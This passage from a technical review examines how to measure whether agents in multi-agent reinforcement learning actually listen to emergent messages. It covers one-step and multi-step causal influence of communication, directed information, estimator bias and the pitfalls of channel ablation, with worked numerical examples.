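By contrast, in a navigation task from *Emergent Communication with World Models* (Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky, 2020), the speaker sees a whole map, while the listener sees only one pixel in each direction. One of two corridors contains a flag, and the listener has time to explore only one of them. Without communication, it finds the flag about half the time. Success well above that rate is strong evidence of listening, because the listener has no other way to learn where the flag is.

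In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) told pairs of language-model agents playing matrix games to exchange ten numbers before acting, without giving the numbers any meaning. In one-shot games with decimal numbers, the five most common numbers made up between 65 and 100 percent of everything the four models sent, and these numbers came from the payoff matrix. As in the earlier experiment, the messages largely reflected information both players could already see.

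Buscemi and colleagues did not treat this structure as proof of communication, so they tested the receivers separately. The receivers' actions depended on the numbers agents had generated, but random numbers inserted from outside had no such effect in one-shot games. Redundant messages can evidently still affect a receiver. All four models sent structured messages, but the effects on cooperation differed between models.

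### What each measure can establish

Lowe and colleagues conclude with a table that classifies eight measures. A measure is sufficient if a positive result proves the property, and necessary if the property cannot occur without a positive result.

| Measure | Sufficient for signaling | Necessary for signaling | Sufficient for listening | Necessary for listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency | Yes | No | No | No |
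| Context independence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Message entropy | No | No | No | No |
| Instantaneous coordination | No | No | Yes | No |
| Message input norm | No | No | No | Yes |
| Higher reward with a channel | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Inspecting messages by eye | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CIC | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The message input norm is the size of the weights that connect incoming messages to the first layer of the listener's network. If it is zero, messages cannot affect the listener. A large norm is only weak evidence that they do, because later layers may cancel or discard the first layer's output. In the matrix games, the message weights were about as large as the payoff weights, even though the messages had hardly any effect. This weakens one of Cowen-Rivers and Naradowsky's two pieces of evidence for listening, that the message weights spread out as success rose above 50 percent.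 The other is a plot of CIC during training.

Entropy is a poor measure by every criterion, because an agent that always sends the same symbol has the lowest possible entropy and conveys nothing. *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (2020) makes the same point and calls the measure hard to interpret, but still reports it. The paper also found higher speaker consistency in teams trained through competition, which tended to perform better. It presents this as evidence of more signaling, which is the most that speaker consistency can show. A team whose networks happened to separate its actions more cleanly could score as high without communicating any better.

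Speaker consistency is not necessary for signaling, because an agent may report what it has seen or done instead of what it is about to do. CIC is not sufficient for signaling, because a listener can react to symbols that a speaker picks at random.

Calling CIC necessary for listening is too strong for the one-step version. A listener that responds to every message can still score zero, as the example of the truthful speaker showed. So can one that stores what it hears and acts on it only several steps later. This second problem could not appear in the matrix games, because each round ended with the next action.

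## Influence over many steps as a difference of entropies

Suppose a listener stands at a fork in a path. The speaker sends "left" or "right", each half the time, and one step later it always sends "go". The listener waits for "go" and then takes the direction it heard first. One-step CIC is zero at both steps, even though the listener does exactly what the speaker tells it. It is zero at the first step because the listener waits whichever direction it hears, and at the second because the message never varies.

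Both groups that introduced the measure knew of this gap. Jaques and colleagues note that metrics covering two consecutive steps miss information that takes several symbols to convey. Lowe and colleagues call one-step CIC an approximation and expect more complex environments to need a measure of long-term behavior.

Looking at a later action would still miss delayed influence. Jaques and colleagues hold the memory state fixed to remove confounding, but the listener at the fork stores the word "left" in that state, so holding it fixed removes the delayed influence too.

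### The listener's history with and without messages

Eccles and colleagues instead compare two versions of the listener's history. The full history at step $t$ contains its observations $o$, its own actions $a$ and the messages $m$:

$$x_t = (o_1, a_1, m_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, m_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Deleting the messages leaves

$$x'_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Multi-step CIC is the difference between two entropies of the listener's next action:

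$$\text{CIC}(x_t) = H(a_t \mid x'_t) - H(a_t \mid x_t).$$

The first entropy is the uncertainty of someone who knows what the listener has seen and done but not the messages it has heard. The second is the uncertainty of someone who also knows those messages. When the listener at the fork finally moves, the first is 0.693 nats and the second is zero, so the listener now gets the full score.

The definition covers all the messages so far but only one action. If several agents speak, it removes all their messages together and so measures their joint influence, not each speaker's share.

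The first entropy is that of the message-free policy, which now averages over whole sequences of messages:

$$\bar{\pi}(a \mid x'_t) = \sum_{\bar{m}} p(\bar{m} \mid x'_t)\, \pi(a \mid x'_t, \bar{m}).$$

The weight $p(\bar{m} \mid x'_t)$ is the probability of a message sequence given everything else in the listener's history. With five symbols, there are almost ten million possible sequences over ten steps, so Eccles and colleagues trained a network to approximate the average over them.

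### Entropy difference and KL divergence for a single history

Eccles and colleagues also equate the entropy difference for a single history with the KL divergence from the message-free policy to the policy given the messages. The two are equal on average but generally not for a single history.

Suppose a speaker sends "nothing" 90 percent of the time and "warning" the other 10 percent. The listener always takes action A after "nothing" and takes A or B with equal probability after "warning". The message-free policy therefore gives A a probability of 0.95 and B a probability of 0.05, and its entropy is 0.199 nats.

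| Message | Probability | Entropy after message | Entropy difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.051 |
| "Warning" | 0.1 | 0.693 | −0.495 | 0.830 |
| Average | | 0.069 | 0.129 | 0.129 |

The warning makes the listener less predictable, so its entropy difference is negative. But the warning changes the listener's behavior far more than "nothing" does, so its KL divergence is larger.

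The reason takes one line of algebra. Write $P$ for the listener's policy after a particular message and $Q$ for the message-free policy. Then

$$H(Q) - H(P) - D_{KL}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_a \big(P(a) - Q(a)\big) \ln Q(a).$$

For the warning, the right-hand side is −0.495 minus 0.830, or −1.325 nats. Averaging $P$ over messages gives $Q$ by definition, so the right-hand side averages to zero. It is also zero for each message if $Q$ gives all actions the same probability. This is why the earlier listener, which went left and right equally often overall, scored 0.368 nats for each symbol by either method.

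The slip did not affect the paper's estimates, because Eccles and colleagues estimate multi-step CIC with the KL divergence. It would mislead anyone who implemented the entropy formula and read the result one step at a time. If they searched a run for its most influential moments, the warnings would rank last. If they used the entropy difference as a reward, it would penalize the speaker for sending the warnings.

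Neuroscientists faced the same choice between entropy difference and KL divergence when measuring how much a single stimulus contributes to the mutual information between stimuli and a neuron's responses. Bezzi (2018), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, gives the example of a neuron that fires when a rat is in one part of a track and is silent elsewhere. The firing rate varies from visit to visit, so the entropy difference can be negative for the place the neuron responds to, even though that place is the most informative one by KL divergence. Bezzi also notes that any weighted mixture of the two quantities averages to the mutual information, so the average alone gives no reason to prefer either one.

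Of these measures, only the KL divergence is never negative, a result of DeWeese and Meister that both Bezzi and *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010) cite. The entropy difference, however, adds up over successive symbols, which is useful when a message has several parts.

Suppose a second symbol follows each warning. Half the time it is "false alarm", and the listener takes A. Otherwise it is "confirmed", and the listener takes B. After "warning, false alarm", the entropy differences of the two symbols are −0.495 and 0.693 nats, which add up exactly to the pair's difference of 0.199 (allowing for rounding). The KL divergences are 0.830 and 0.693, but the pair's divergence is only 0.051, because the listener does what it nearly always does. So a researcher can divide a single run's entropy difference among its symbols, but can divide the KL divergence this way only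 when averaging over runs.

### What each version holds fixed

The one-step algorithm holds the speaker's observation fixed, so it gave zero for the truthful speaker whose payoffs determined its message. Multi-step CIC holds only the listener's history fixed, so the message can still vary with anything the speaker knows that the listener does not.

Suppose that in the two-landmark task the speaker always names the target's color correctly and the listener always goes to the landmark of that color. One-step CIC is then zero, but the history-based version gives 0.693 nats, because both symbols are equally likely from the listener's side. The weights used in the history-based version fall between the speaker's own and the pooled weights of Janzing and colleagues.

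This helps only if the speaker has private information. If the payoffs in a matrix game determine the speaker's message, the listener's history determines it too, and the score is zero again. In the lamp example, a listener that follows the lamp and one that follows the symbol both score zero, because messages that contradict the lamp have no weight in the average.

The history-based version is still causal, even though it weights messages by how often they occur and not by how often a researcher inserts them. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, shows that setting all of a variable's direct causes by hand produces the same distribution as observing them at those values. The direct causes of the listener's action are the inputs to its policy, and the full history contains them all. Differences between the action probabilities for different message sequences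 are therefore effects of the messages. The argument fails if the policy has an input missing from the history, such as memory carried over from an earlier episode.

### Past actions as carriers of earlier messages

Eccles and colleagues remove the messages from the history but keep the listener's past actions. Those actions may already reveal what the messages were.

Suppose that a speaker sends "left" or "right" once, with equal probability, and the listener walks in that direction for ten steps. The first step scores 0.693 nats. The remaining nine score zero because the history without messages now includes the first move, which already reveals the message. The measure therefore captures the message's influence on only the first move, even though the message determined all ten.

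The score also falls for a less reliable listener, but more gradually. Suppose the listener hears A or B once and then decides afresh at every step, going left with probability 0.9 if it heard A and 0.1 if it heard B. The first step scores 0.368 nats, as before. After one move to the left, A is already 90 percent likely, so the message-free policy goes left again with probability 0.82, and the second step scores 0.146. The third scores 0.083 on average. The listener responds to the remembered symbol equally strongly throughout, so a score that falls during an episode is not evidence that the listener has stopped using what it heard.

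Deleting past actions from the history would not fix this, because what the listener sees also reveals the message. An agent standing beside the left-hand landmark, for example, has probably heard "left". Any consequence of a message that remains in the history lowers the message's later scores. The problem is much smaller for delayed influence. The fork example works because waiting looks the same after either message, so the listener's first real move still receives full credit.

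### Directed information

Adding up the average scores over an episode gives a quantity that information theorists had defined long before. Massey introduced directed information in 1990, and Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace its origins to work by Marko in the 1960s. If $M_t$ is the last message to arrive before action $A_t$, the directed information from messages to actions over $n$ steps is

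$$I(M_{1:n} \to A_{1:n}) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(M_{1:t}; A_t \mid A_{1:t-1}).$$

Each term measures what the messages so far reveal about the current action beyond what past actions reveal. Multi-step CIC also holds the listener's observations fixed, so its sum corresponds to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} I(M_{1:t}; A_t \mid A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t}).$$

This is directed information with side information, which *Causal conditioning and instantaneous coupling in causality graphs* (2012) calls causally conditioned.

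The direction matters when the speaker reacts to the listener. For example, a listener might move left or right at random ten times while a speaker names each move just after it happens. The mutual information between the two sequences is then 6.93 nats, but the directed information from messages to actions is zero because all the dependence runs from actions to messages. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) shows that, in general, mutual information is the sum of a forward flow and a feedback flow, so it equals directed information only if there is no feedback.

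However, directed information is not necessarily causal. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), a set of research notes, questions the causal reading because the measure seems to ignore confounding, but adds that Raginsky's paper weakens this objection. For trained agents, whether the causal reading holds depends on which variables we condition on. If we leave out the listener's observations, the lamp alone could produce directed information from messages to actions.

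No term in the sum is negative, so the total grows with the length of the sequence even if the process does not change. Comparing agents by their totals therefore makes sense only for episodes of equal length, and dividing by the number of steps is safer. A related measure, transfer entropy, uses a fixed number of past steps instead of the whole past. It would need a shorter record of messages, but would miss any influence delayed by more than that number of steps.

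### A message's total effect

The sum over steps still measures only how much information from the message reaches the actions, not how much the message changes later behavior. The listener that walks left for ten steps has a total of 0.693 nats, the same as one that takes a single step left and stops, because a choice between two equally likely directions contains 0.693 nats however long the listener keeps to it.

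Measuring the total effect requires an intervention on one message, after which everything else runs its course. In Raginsky's account, the researcher replaces the rule that normally produces a variable with a chosen value and leaves all the other rules in place. Only variables downstream of it can change. For a message, these include the listener's later actions, what it sees as a result, and whatever the speaker says in reply. The quantity of interest is then the distribution of the rest of the episode,

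$$P(a_{t+1}, \dots, a_T \mid do(m_t = m)),$$

and how it differs from one message $m$ to another.

Influence over many steps can be larger or smaller than the sum of the step-by-step scores. Suppose a speaker sends "right" by mistake, sees the listener set off, and sends a correction. Both messages influence the listener's moves, but the mistaken one may have almost no effect on where the listener ends up.

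Eccles and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in a game called Treasure Hunt, where one agent can find the treasure but never reach it, and its partner can reach it but has to search several tunnels. After 100 steps, the researchers replaced every message to the partner with the symbol that most strongly indicated a particular tunnel. In the pair with the median reward, the partner's average time to get near the bottom of that tunnel fell from 100.6 steps to 36.1. In the best pair, it fell from 85.4 to 41.3.

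The result applies to a constant stream of messages rather than a single message, and it depends on the researchers' choice of symbol and destination. It includes the moves that multi-step CIC leaves out, because it counts the partner's whole journey. Computing it requires running the environment forward from each replaced message, many times if the agents act at random, whereas multi-step CIC needs only the listener's probabilities at each step.

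## Estimating the measure with a learned message-free policy

The message-free policy in multi-step CIC averages over far too many message sequences to list. An episode of Treasure Hunt lasts 500 steps and the speaker sends one of five symbols at each step, so the number of possible sequences has about 350 digits.

Calculating the weight of each sequence would also require working out everything the speaker might have observed along the way. Eccles and colleagues avoid both problems by training a network to output the average directly. Message sequences occur in the recorded episodes with the right probabilities, so a network trained on enough episodes learns the correctly weighted average without anyone calculating the weights.

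### Replaying an episode without its messages

The procedure has five steps:

1. Let the agents play an episode, and record the listener's observations, its actions and the messages it receives.
2. Run the listener's network through the episode and note its action probabilities at each step, $\pi(a \mid x_t)$.
3. Run the network through the same episode again, with the same observations and actions but with zeros in place of every message. Call the resulting probabilities $\hat{\pi}(a \mid x'_t)$.
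4. Train the network so that the output of step 3 predicts the output of step 2.
5. Take the KL divergence from $\hat{\pi}$ to $\pi$ at each step as the estimate of CIC.

Step 3 gives the listener the observations from the original episode instead of rerunning the environment, even where the listener would have gone elsewhere without the messages. The listener rebuilds its memory from the start of the episode, because memory from the original run would contain information from the messages.

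Step 4 minimizes the cross-entropy between the two outputs:

$$L_{ce}(x_t) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_t) \ln \hat{\pi}(a \mid x'_t).$$

Since $\hat{\pi}$ cannot see the messages, it must give the same output for every message sequence that could accompany a given $x'_t$. Averaged over those sequences, the loss equals the entropy of the true message-free policy $\bar{\pi}$ plus the KL divergence $D_{KL}(\bar{\pi} \,\Vert\, \hat{\pi})$. Training cannot change the entropy term, so the loss is lowest when $\hat{\pi}$ equals $\bar{\pi}$. Implementations need to use this equation rather than the paper's pseudocode, which omits the minus sign and would push $\hat{\pi}$ away from $\bar{\pi}$.

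During step 4, the program treats $\pi$ as a fixed target and sends no gradient through it. Otherwise training could also lower the loss by changing $\pi$. The easiest way would be to make the listener take the action that $\hat{\pi}$ favors, whatever message it receives, which would destroy the behavior the researcher wants to measure.

### One network in two roles

The pseudocode uses the same policy function, memory-update rule and initial memory state in both runs. The runs therefore share all their weights and differ only in the messages and the memory that results from them.

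Sharing parameters avoids the need for a second network, but it means that fitting the average can alter the listener. The target is held fixed, so no gradient flows through the full policy's output, but each update to $\hat{\pi}$ changes parameters that the full policy also uses. Eccles and colleagues gave the cross-entropy loss a small weight relative to the rest of the training objective, 0.01 in Treasure Hunt and 0.001 in a simpler task with handwritten digits. In the digit task, they found no significant difference in results for weights from 0.001 to 0.1, while a weight of zero did worse. They selected these settings by reward, so the comparison does not show how accurately $\hat{\pi}$ matched the true average.

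A researcher who wants only a measurement can avoid the problem by freezing both agents after training and fitting a copy of the listener's network to the frozen original. This also keeps the target fixed. While the agents are learning, any change in either agent's policy can change the correct average, and $\hat{\pi}$ must then be updated to match.

Step 4 trains the network to give the average response when it receives the zeros from step 3. This training distinguishes them from the odd baseline in the formal definition of positive listening, which they resemble. Without step 4, the calculation would amount to blanking the channel of a network that had never been trained on blank input. In the digit task, the zeros also differ from every real message, because the listener receives each symbol as a list of numbers with a single 1 marking the symbol and zeros elsewhere.

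Eccles and colleagues also describe a one-step version, which replaces only the latest message with zeros. The network must be trained separately for this version, because learning to average over whole message sequences does not teach it to average over the last message alone.

### How a poor fit inflates the score

Suppose that $\hat{\pi}$ has not quite learned the average. The estimate for one message sequence is

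$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \hat{\pi}) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\bar{\pi}(a)} + \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\bar{\pi}(a)}{\hat{\pi}(a)}.$$

Now average over message sequences, holding the rest of the history fixed. The first sum becomes the true CIC. In the second, only $\pi(a)$ varies with the messages, and its average is $\bar{\pi}(a)$ by definition. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \hat{\pi})\big] = \text{CIC} + D_{KL}(\bar{\pi} \,\Vert\, \hat{\pi}).$$

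The last term is never negative, so a poor fit can only raise the expected score. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gives the same identity for mutual information in general and traces the upper bound to Barber and Agakov.

Suppose that, for the 90 percent listener with A and B equally common, $\hat{\pi}$ estimates the probability of going left as 0.7 when the true average is 0.5. The table also shows a listener that ignores messages and chooses its direction by a fair coin flip.

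| Case | True value (nats) | Estimate (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent listener, after A | 0.368 | 0.116 |
| 90 percent listener, after B | 0.368 | 0.794 |
| 90 percent listener, average | 0.368 | 0.455 |
| Listener that ignores messages | 0 | 0.087 |

The average is too high by 0.087 nats, and the same error gives the inattentive listener a positive score. The estimates for single messages have much larger errors, and the one for A is too low. The guarantee applies only to the average, so a list of the most influential moments in an episode may reflect the errors in $\hat{\pi}$ more than the listener's behavior.

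A score near zero is safer to interpret than a high one because, apart from sampling noise, a badly fitted average can only raise the estimate. There is no limit to how much it can raise it. If $\hat{\pi}$ put the probability of going left at 0.99, the average estimate would be 1.98 nats, almost three times the maximum of the true measure for two actions. An average above the logarithm of the number of actions therefore always means the fit is bad.

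*Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* (2019) uses the same estimator to predict how much a planned experiment will reveal. It distinguishes errors caused by too few samples, too little training, and a network that cannot represent the right answer. More data and longer training do not remove the last kind.

This kind of limitation can arise when actions are continuous. *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting* (Villanger and Bojesen, 2023) represents such actions with a normal distribution whose mean and spread come from the network. Suppose that a listener moves to about −1 after one message and about +1 after another, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the messages are equally common, the true score is 0.693 nats. The true message-free policy has two peaks, which a normal distribution cannot represent. The best fit is a single wide peak centered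 on zero, so the estimate is 2.31 nats even after perfect training. With a short list of discrete actions, this cannot happen for any single history, because the network can output any set of probabilities.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the listener's real action probabilities. If the researcher has to learn those too, for instance by training a model on another agent's observed behavior, errors in the two learned distributions can push the estimate in opposite directions. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* therefore describes the estimate with two learned distributions as neither an upper nor a lower bound.

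### Checking the fit

The most basic check is to fit $\hat{\pi}$ on some episodes and compute CIC on others. In a long episode, the combination of observations and actions is probably unique, so a large enough network could memorize it together with the response that followed. The network would then reproduce the full policy on those episodes without seeing any messages, and the estimated influence would be close to zero even for a very attentive listener. The upward bias derived above holds only if $\hat{\pi}$ has had no chance to learn from the particular messages in the test.

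Held-out episodes also help choose between fitted versions of $\hat{\pi}$. The difference between their average cross-entropies equals the difference between their errors, so the version with the lowest cross-entropy gives the lowest and most accurate estimate. The size of the remaining error is unknown, because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the true message-free policy, which nobody has measured.

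When data are scarce, cross-fitting makes better use of them by dividing the episodes into groups and testing each group with a network fitted to the others. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* uses cross-fitting to estimate a different quantity, how much a message reveals about whether its sender answered correctly. It compares this estimate with a reference value computed after permuting the data, which shows how large the estimate can be when there is no real association.

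For the equivalent reference here, the messages have to be scrambled throughout training, as in the control experiment by Lowe and colleagues, so that the listener gains nothing by responding to them. Scrambling them only after training does not make the true CIC zero, because a listener that goes left after a meaningful A also goes left after a random one. Training also has to exclude any loss that rewards listening for its own sake, since that would teach the listener to respond to noise. Even then, the score may include a little leftover sensitivity as well as estimation error.

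If the listener receives the same symbol at every step, the messages cannot make any difference and the true score is exactly zero. Any score that remains after refitting $\hat{\pi}$ is error. This is only a rough guide to the error with real messages, where the average is harder to learn. But the test is very good at catching programming mistakes, and would have exposed the constant that seems to have been added to Lowe and colleagues' scores.

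The digit task allows the learned estimate to be checked against a known positive value. Each agent sees one handwritten digit, the speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener has to name the sum of the two digits. If the speaker identifies its digit perfectly, the listener adds perfectly and all ten digits are equally common, the message narrows the listener's answer from ten equally likely sums to one, so CIC is $\ln 10$, or 2.303 nats. For imperfect agents, the researcher can still compute the exact score for comparison by feeding the listener each of the 20 symbols and weighting its responses by how often the speaker uses each symbol.

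Refitting $\hat{\pi}$ with different random seeds for the same frozen agents shows how much the score depends on the fit. Retraining the agents with different seeds shows how much communication varies from pair to pair. Eccles and colleagues trained 50 pairs for each of their main settings, but a spread across pairs includes both kinds of variation, and separating them requires refitting $\hat{\pi}$ several times for each pair.

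### Enumeration, sampling and learning compared

Exact enumeration has no estimation error, so it is the best choice for one-step CIC with a small vocabulary. With a large vocabulary, researchers can average the listener's responses to sampled messages instead. The direction of the error depends on whether that average includes the message actually sent.

Poole and colleagues show that including it gives an estimate that is too low on average and can never exceed $\ln K$, where $K$ is the number of messages in the average. Leaving it out gives an estimate that is too high. For the 90 percent listener, whose true score is 0.368 nats, the expected estimates are:

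| Alternative messages drawn | Actual message included | Actual message left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 0.879 |
| 9 | 0.335 | 0.408 |

Computing both takes almost no extra computation because they use the same responses, and the gap between them shows whether the sample is large enough. The upward error comes from taking the logarithm of a noisy average. *Mean–Variance Risk-Aware Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Nonlinear Models* (2026) describes the same bias and notes that it disappears as the sample grows. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) derives a more accurate sampling method for discrete outcomes, which is relevant here because a listener usually chooses from a short list of actions.

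These bounds hold only if the alternatives come from the speaker's own policy. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) rewards agents for influencing one another toward unfamiliar situations, and its program compares the response to a message with the equally weighted average of the responses to all the other messages. With two symbols, the 90 percent listener would score 1.758 nats, nearly five times its CIC, though the gap shrinks as the vocabulary grows. This may be adequate as a reward, where the ranking of messages matters more than the size of the score, but the scores are not comparable with CIC.

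Kölle and colleagues also reduce the computation needed for sampling. Messages enter their network near the end, so the program processes each observation once and reruns only the later layers for each alternative message.

Estimating multi-step CIC by sampling raises the weighting problem again. The alternatives would have to be whole message sequences that fit the listener's recorded observations and actions. Rerunning the speaker would produce a different episode, and replaying the speaker's own observations would hold fixed private information that should vary in multi-step CIC. The learned policy requires neither a rerun nor a replay, as the table shows.

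| Method | Access needed | Runs of the listener's network | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enumeration | Listener's network and speaker's policy | One per possible message, or per sequence for multi-step CIC | None |
| Sampling, actual message included | Listener's network and draws from the speaker's policy | One per sampled message | Too low |
| Sampling, actual message left out | Same | One per sampled message | Too high |
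| Learned message-free policy | Listener's network and recorded episodes | Two per step, plus training | Too high |

The learned policy also uses computation more efficiently, because a trained network can apply what it learned from one history to similar ones, while sampling has to build a new average for every step it tests. *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* compared the two approaches with equal computing budgets on problems with known answers. In both problems where the comparison was possible, the squared bias of the learned average was 60 to 70 times smaller than that of the sampled one. In a further test with a fixed budget, errors were lowest when training used between 50% and 90% of the budget.

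### Continuous messages

Some agents exchange lists of real numbers instead of symbols, so their possible messages cannot be enumerated. Sampling from the speaker still works, and so does the learned policy, because its training involves only messages that occurred in recorded episodes. The maximum score stays the same because it depends on the number of actions.

But zeros may now be a real message. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models*, Martinez, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to model the environment and send messages to another that acts. Every number in a message lies between −1 and 1, so a message of all zeros is in the middle of the range. If zeros also had to signal that the network should give its average response, the two meanings would conflict whenever the speaker sent something close to zero.

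Martinez and colleagues measure influence as the KL divergence between the listener's policy given zeros and its policy given the actual message. They describe the zeros as a non-informative message, but they do not train the listener to respond to zeros with its average policy. Their measure is therefore how far a message moves the listener from its response to one particular input, which may be far from its average response. Suppose a listener goes left with probability 0.9 after every message the speaker actually uses, but with probability 0.5 after zeros. CIC is zero because the speaker's choice of message makes no difference, but their measure is 0.511 nats for each of those messages. They also reverse the order of the two distributions, so the average would generally differ from the mutual information even if the response to zeros were the true average.

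Adding one input to the listener's network removes the conflict. The input is 1 when the messages are hidden and 0 otherwise, and step 4 trains the network to give its average response when the input is 1. The same change helps with discrete symbols if a program represents silence as all zeros. Villanger and Bojesen's agents would need some marker of this kind, because each number in their messages lies on a circle, with −1 and 1 counting as the same point, so no value is a natural blank. Their method encourages speakers to spread their messages apart and does not measure listening.

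Martinez and colleagues' design also requires choosing which observations to hold fixed. Both agents receive the same observations, and the speaker computes its message deterministically from the most recent ones. Holding all past observations fixed would therefore determine the message, and CIC would be zero however much the listener relied on the message. Holding only the current observation fixed lets the message vary with earlier ones. Differences in the listener's response are still effects of the message, because the listener's policy takes only the current observation and the message as inputs.

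## Why removing the channel and checking reward does not settle the matter

A simpler test for communication, called ablation, removes the channel and measures how much reward the agents lose. It needs no action probabilities, and it expresses the result in the quantity the agents were trained to maximize. But ablation is meant to measure how valuable communication is, which differs from how much messages influence the agents, and it can get even the value wrong.

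### Two different tests

A researcher can remove the channel after training or before it. Let $J$ be the average reward of a speaker with policy $\pi_S$ and a listener with policy $\pi_L$. The first test blanks the channel of a trained pair:

$$\Delta_{\text{blank}} = J(\pi_S, \pi_L) - J(\pi_S, \pi_L^{\mathbf{0}}),$$

where $\pi_L^{\mathbf{0}}$ is the same listener receiving zeros in place of every message. The second test trains a new pair, $\pi'_S$ and $\pi'_L$, that never has a channel:

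$$\Delta_{\text{retrain}} = J(\pi_S, \pi_L) - J(\pi'_S, \pi'_L).$$

Blanking compares the same pair of agents with and without the channel, though the pair never trained without it, so the difference in reward measures how badly these agents cope when their usual input disappears. Retraining compares two pairs, each tested under the condition it was trained for, and so measures how much better agents do when they can learn with a channel.

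Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEN*, ran both tests on agents that send one of four symbols per step. In a two-agent navigation task, each agent knows only its partner's goal. Agents trained with messages earned 9.82 more reward per episode than agents trained the same way without them. In larger groups, the agents form a ring, and each knows only the next agent's goal. Removing incoming messages from trained agents in these groups lowered reward by 6.44 with three agents, 4.64 with four and 0.41 with six.

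### A listener that needs messages but ignores what they say

Suppose that a target lies to the left or right with equal probability and the listener can see which. Its observation $s$ is +1 if the target is on the right and −1 if it is on the left. The speaker sends one of two symbols, which reach the listener as a pair of numbers, $m_1$ and $m_2$. Exactly one of them is 1 and the other is 0. The listener goes right if

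$$2s + 3(m_1 + m_2) - 3 > 0$$

and left otherwise.

Since $m_1 + m_2$ is always 1, the last two terms cancel and leave $2s$. The listener goes to the target whichever symbol arrives, so CIC and channel capacity are both zero.

Blanking sets both numbers to zero. The sum is then $2s - 3$, which is −1 or −5, so the listener always goes left. It reaches the target only half the time, which halves its reward. A researcher who relied on this test would credit communication with half of the pair's reward.

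A trained network could easily end up like this. Because one of the two numbers is always 1, adding the same amount to both message weights has the same effect as changing the network's constant term. Training adjusts them all together, and nothing in it keeps the constant out of the message weights. Lowe and colleagues warn more generally that networks are sensitive to changes in the distribution of their inputs, so setting messages to zero can make agents fail even if the messages contain nothing useful.

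The example also shows a weakness in their formal definition of positive listening, which compares the response to a message with the response to zeros. When the target is on the right, this listener goes right after either symbol and left after zeros, so it counts as listening. The definition can wrongly count an agent as listening, but it never misses one that distinguishes between messages, because if the responses to two messages differ, at least one must also differ from the response to zeros. Comparing the responses to two real messages would still detect agents that distinguish between messages, and it would exclude the listener in the example.

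Other replacements do better than zeros here. The listener loses no reward if it always receives the first symbol, symbols taken from other episodes, or the average message, in which both numbers are 0.5. But random noise can still fail, even if it matches the mean and variance of real messages. If each number is drawn independently from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, the two no longer always sum to 1, and the listener goes the wrong way about 17 percent of the time.

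### The same dispute in interpretability

Researchers who study the internals of neural networks have argued over this problem for years. They often delete part of a network's input, or a component's output, and treat the drop in performance as a measure of how important the deleted part was.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues showed how misleading the drop in performance can be. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each image with a constant color. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 percent on intact images to 0.5 percent on the altered ones, but new classifiers trained on the altered images reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for the task had survived, although the original network could not use it.

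Their method, remove-and-retrain, therefore trains a new network after each deletion. They argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the network has learned to treat it that way. The learned message-free policy applies the same principle to zeros. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) rates remove-and-retrain among the more defensible tests because it controls for distribution shift, but notes that the computation required has limited it to small-scale use.

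Hooker and colleagues also concede that the retrained network is not the one whose behavior they set out to explain. If accuracy does not drop, the deleted inputs may have been uninformative, or other inputs may have carried the same information. These limitations matter less for the paper's goal of comparing methods of ranking inputs than for measuring communication. If a silent pair earns as much reward as a talking pair, the task can be done without messages, but the talking pair may still have used them.

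*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) examines how unfamiliar input affects a network's internal workings. A language model read sentences in which one person gives something to another, and had to name the recipient. Some of the model's components, called attention heads, copy the name they attend to. On ordinary sentences, these heads placed an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When the researchers added random noise to one of the names, the heads split their attention almost evenly, 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. When the researchers swapped one name for the other instead, the heads kept their usual pattern, with the roles reversed. The noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible and extend the concern to any intervention that gives a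 network unfamiliar inputs, including ablation.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, which removes information the network was using, from spoofing, which inserts something false, so that the network treats the input as a different one or responds in a way it never did in training. Every replacement value that ignores the input deletes the same information, so any differences between replacements come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least damage. For the median component in their main test, that constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zeros and 33 percent as much as the average value.

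In the example above, the least damaging constant is either of the real symbols, which does no damage, so all the reward lost to blanking came from spoofing. The average message also works because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, averages and values taken from other inputs delete what varies and preserve what stays constant. The sum of these messages stays constant, and the listener needed only that sum.

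Li and Janson also measure damage against the network's original outputs, whereas a reward-ablation test measures it against success. Applied to a listener, their method would compare its action probabilities before and after the message is replaced. The probabilities after replacement then serve as a poorly fitted message-free policy, so even the best constant message gives an average KL divergence at least as high as CIC. For the 90 percent listener, always substituting A gives 0.879 nats, compared with a CIC of 0.368. Substituting an input that made the listener go left or right with equal probability, if one existed, would give exactly the CIC. An ablation test that compares behavior is thus a rough version of CIC, and the remaining problems come from using reward.

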